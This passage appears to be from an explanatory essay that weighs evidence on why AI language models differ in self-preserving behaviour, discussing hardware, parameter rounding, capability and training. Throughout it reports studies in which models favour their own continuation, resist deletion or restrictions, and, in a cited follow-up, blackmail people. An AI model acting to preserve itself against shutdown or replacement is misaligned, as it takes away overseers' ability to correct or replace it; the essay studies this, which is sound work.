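These models all run on silicon, so their substrate can't explain why one favours itself about twenty times as often as another. The rates should all be near zero if silicon prevented self-preserving behaviour, and all high if intelligence in silicon guaranteed it.

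The comparison can't show that material has no effect, however, because all of the systems run on the same kind of hardware. That hardware can't explain the differences between them, but it could still affect how they all behave. A language model should give the same answers on any hardware that performs the same calculations, but we can't infer from this what a system with living neurons would do.

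A slight change in how a model's calculations are organized can change its behavior, even on equally suitable hardware. Migliarini and colleagues tested a small Llama model after rounding its parameters, as engineers often do to save memory. Moderate rounding hardly changed its rate, but severe rounding lowered it from 66% to 42%.

The five models' similar science scores also show that this level of ability doesn't determine how strongly a model favours itself. Ability might still have some effect, but the evidence about its direction is mixed. The three most capable models resisted most in the maths test, but in the role-swapping experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b favoured itself in 70% of scenarios when it reasoned briefly and in 38% when it reasoned at length. One set of science questions is a crude measure of intelligence, and future systems may be far more capable than these.

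That leaves training as a likely source of the differences, but the comparison alone can't establish this, because the models also differ in size and design and their training wasn't assigned at random. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the training and keep most other things the same, such as Anthropic's follow-up on blackmail and the fine-tuning experiments with impermanence answers.

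Training doesn't give a model one fixed level of self-preservation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the threat of deletion with restrictions, the share of conversations in which Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted and blocked the outcome fell by 39 percentage points. The share for Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed, whichever feature of the scenarios they altered.
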